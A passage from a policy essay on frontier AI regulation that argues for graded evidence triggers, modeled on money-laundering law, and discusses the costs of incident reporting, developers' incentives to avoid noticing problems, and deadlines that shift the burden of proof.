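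Generating evidence first has its own difficulties. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes the final report's concern that governments may struggle to define a reportable event and to find enough staff to monitor reports. A badly drawn definition excludes incidents that reporting is meant to capture, as when California officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported. Unless lawmakers decide in advance what evidence would justify stronger duties, companies can keep asking for more evidence, causing the delay that Casper and colleagues warn about.

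### Graded triggers

A graded law uses a low standard for light duties and a higher one for heavier duties. US chemical law and the rules on money laundering both do this. A bank files a report when it suspects laundering. Investigators who reasonably suspect a person, based on "credible evidence", can have financial institutions across the country search their records for that person. They did so for 6,883 people in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. A prison sentence requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

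The main advantage of grading is that weak evidence leads to further investigation, whereas a single trigger forces a choice between ignoring a warning and overreacting to it. Grading also narrows the disagreement described above, because someone who rejects a 3% estimate as a reason to stop a model may still accept it as a reason to run another test.

But a duty that seems cheap can be expensive in practice. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on their anti-money-laundering duties. A low standard for reporting AI incidents needs a short form and a clear list of minor events to exclude. Otherwise, companies will hire lawyers to decide what to report and will still report everything.

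A report also becomes expensive if it is likely to lead to a requirement for costly safeguards. Suppose a report costs $200,000 to prepare, and one in five leads to safeguards that cost $50 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $10.2 million, so the developer has nearly as strong a reason to avoid noticing the problem as it would under a single high trigger. Protecting reports from use as admissions reduces the risk of penalties but not the cost of the safeguards. Outside audits, whistleblowers and penalties for concealment would still be necessary, because they make it likely that the regulator will learn of the danger even if the developer doesn't report it.

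Each additional level gives lawyers another boundary to dispute. Moving between levels also takes time, and a laboratory trial can last longer than a model stays at the frontier. The EPA's slow progress with chemical testing shows that a regulator can get stuck at the lowest level for decades. A deadline would help. If the developer has not produced the larger study within 90 days, for example, the law could treat the model as having the capability until the developer produces it. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer only after a specific warning, and would give the developer a reason not to delay the test.
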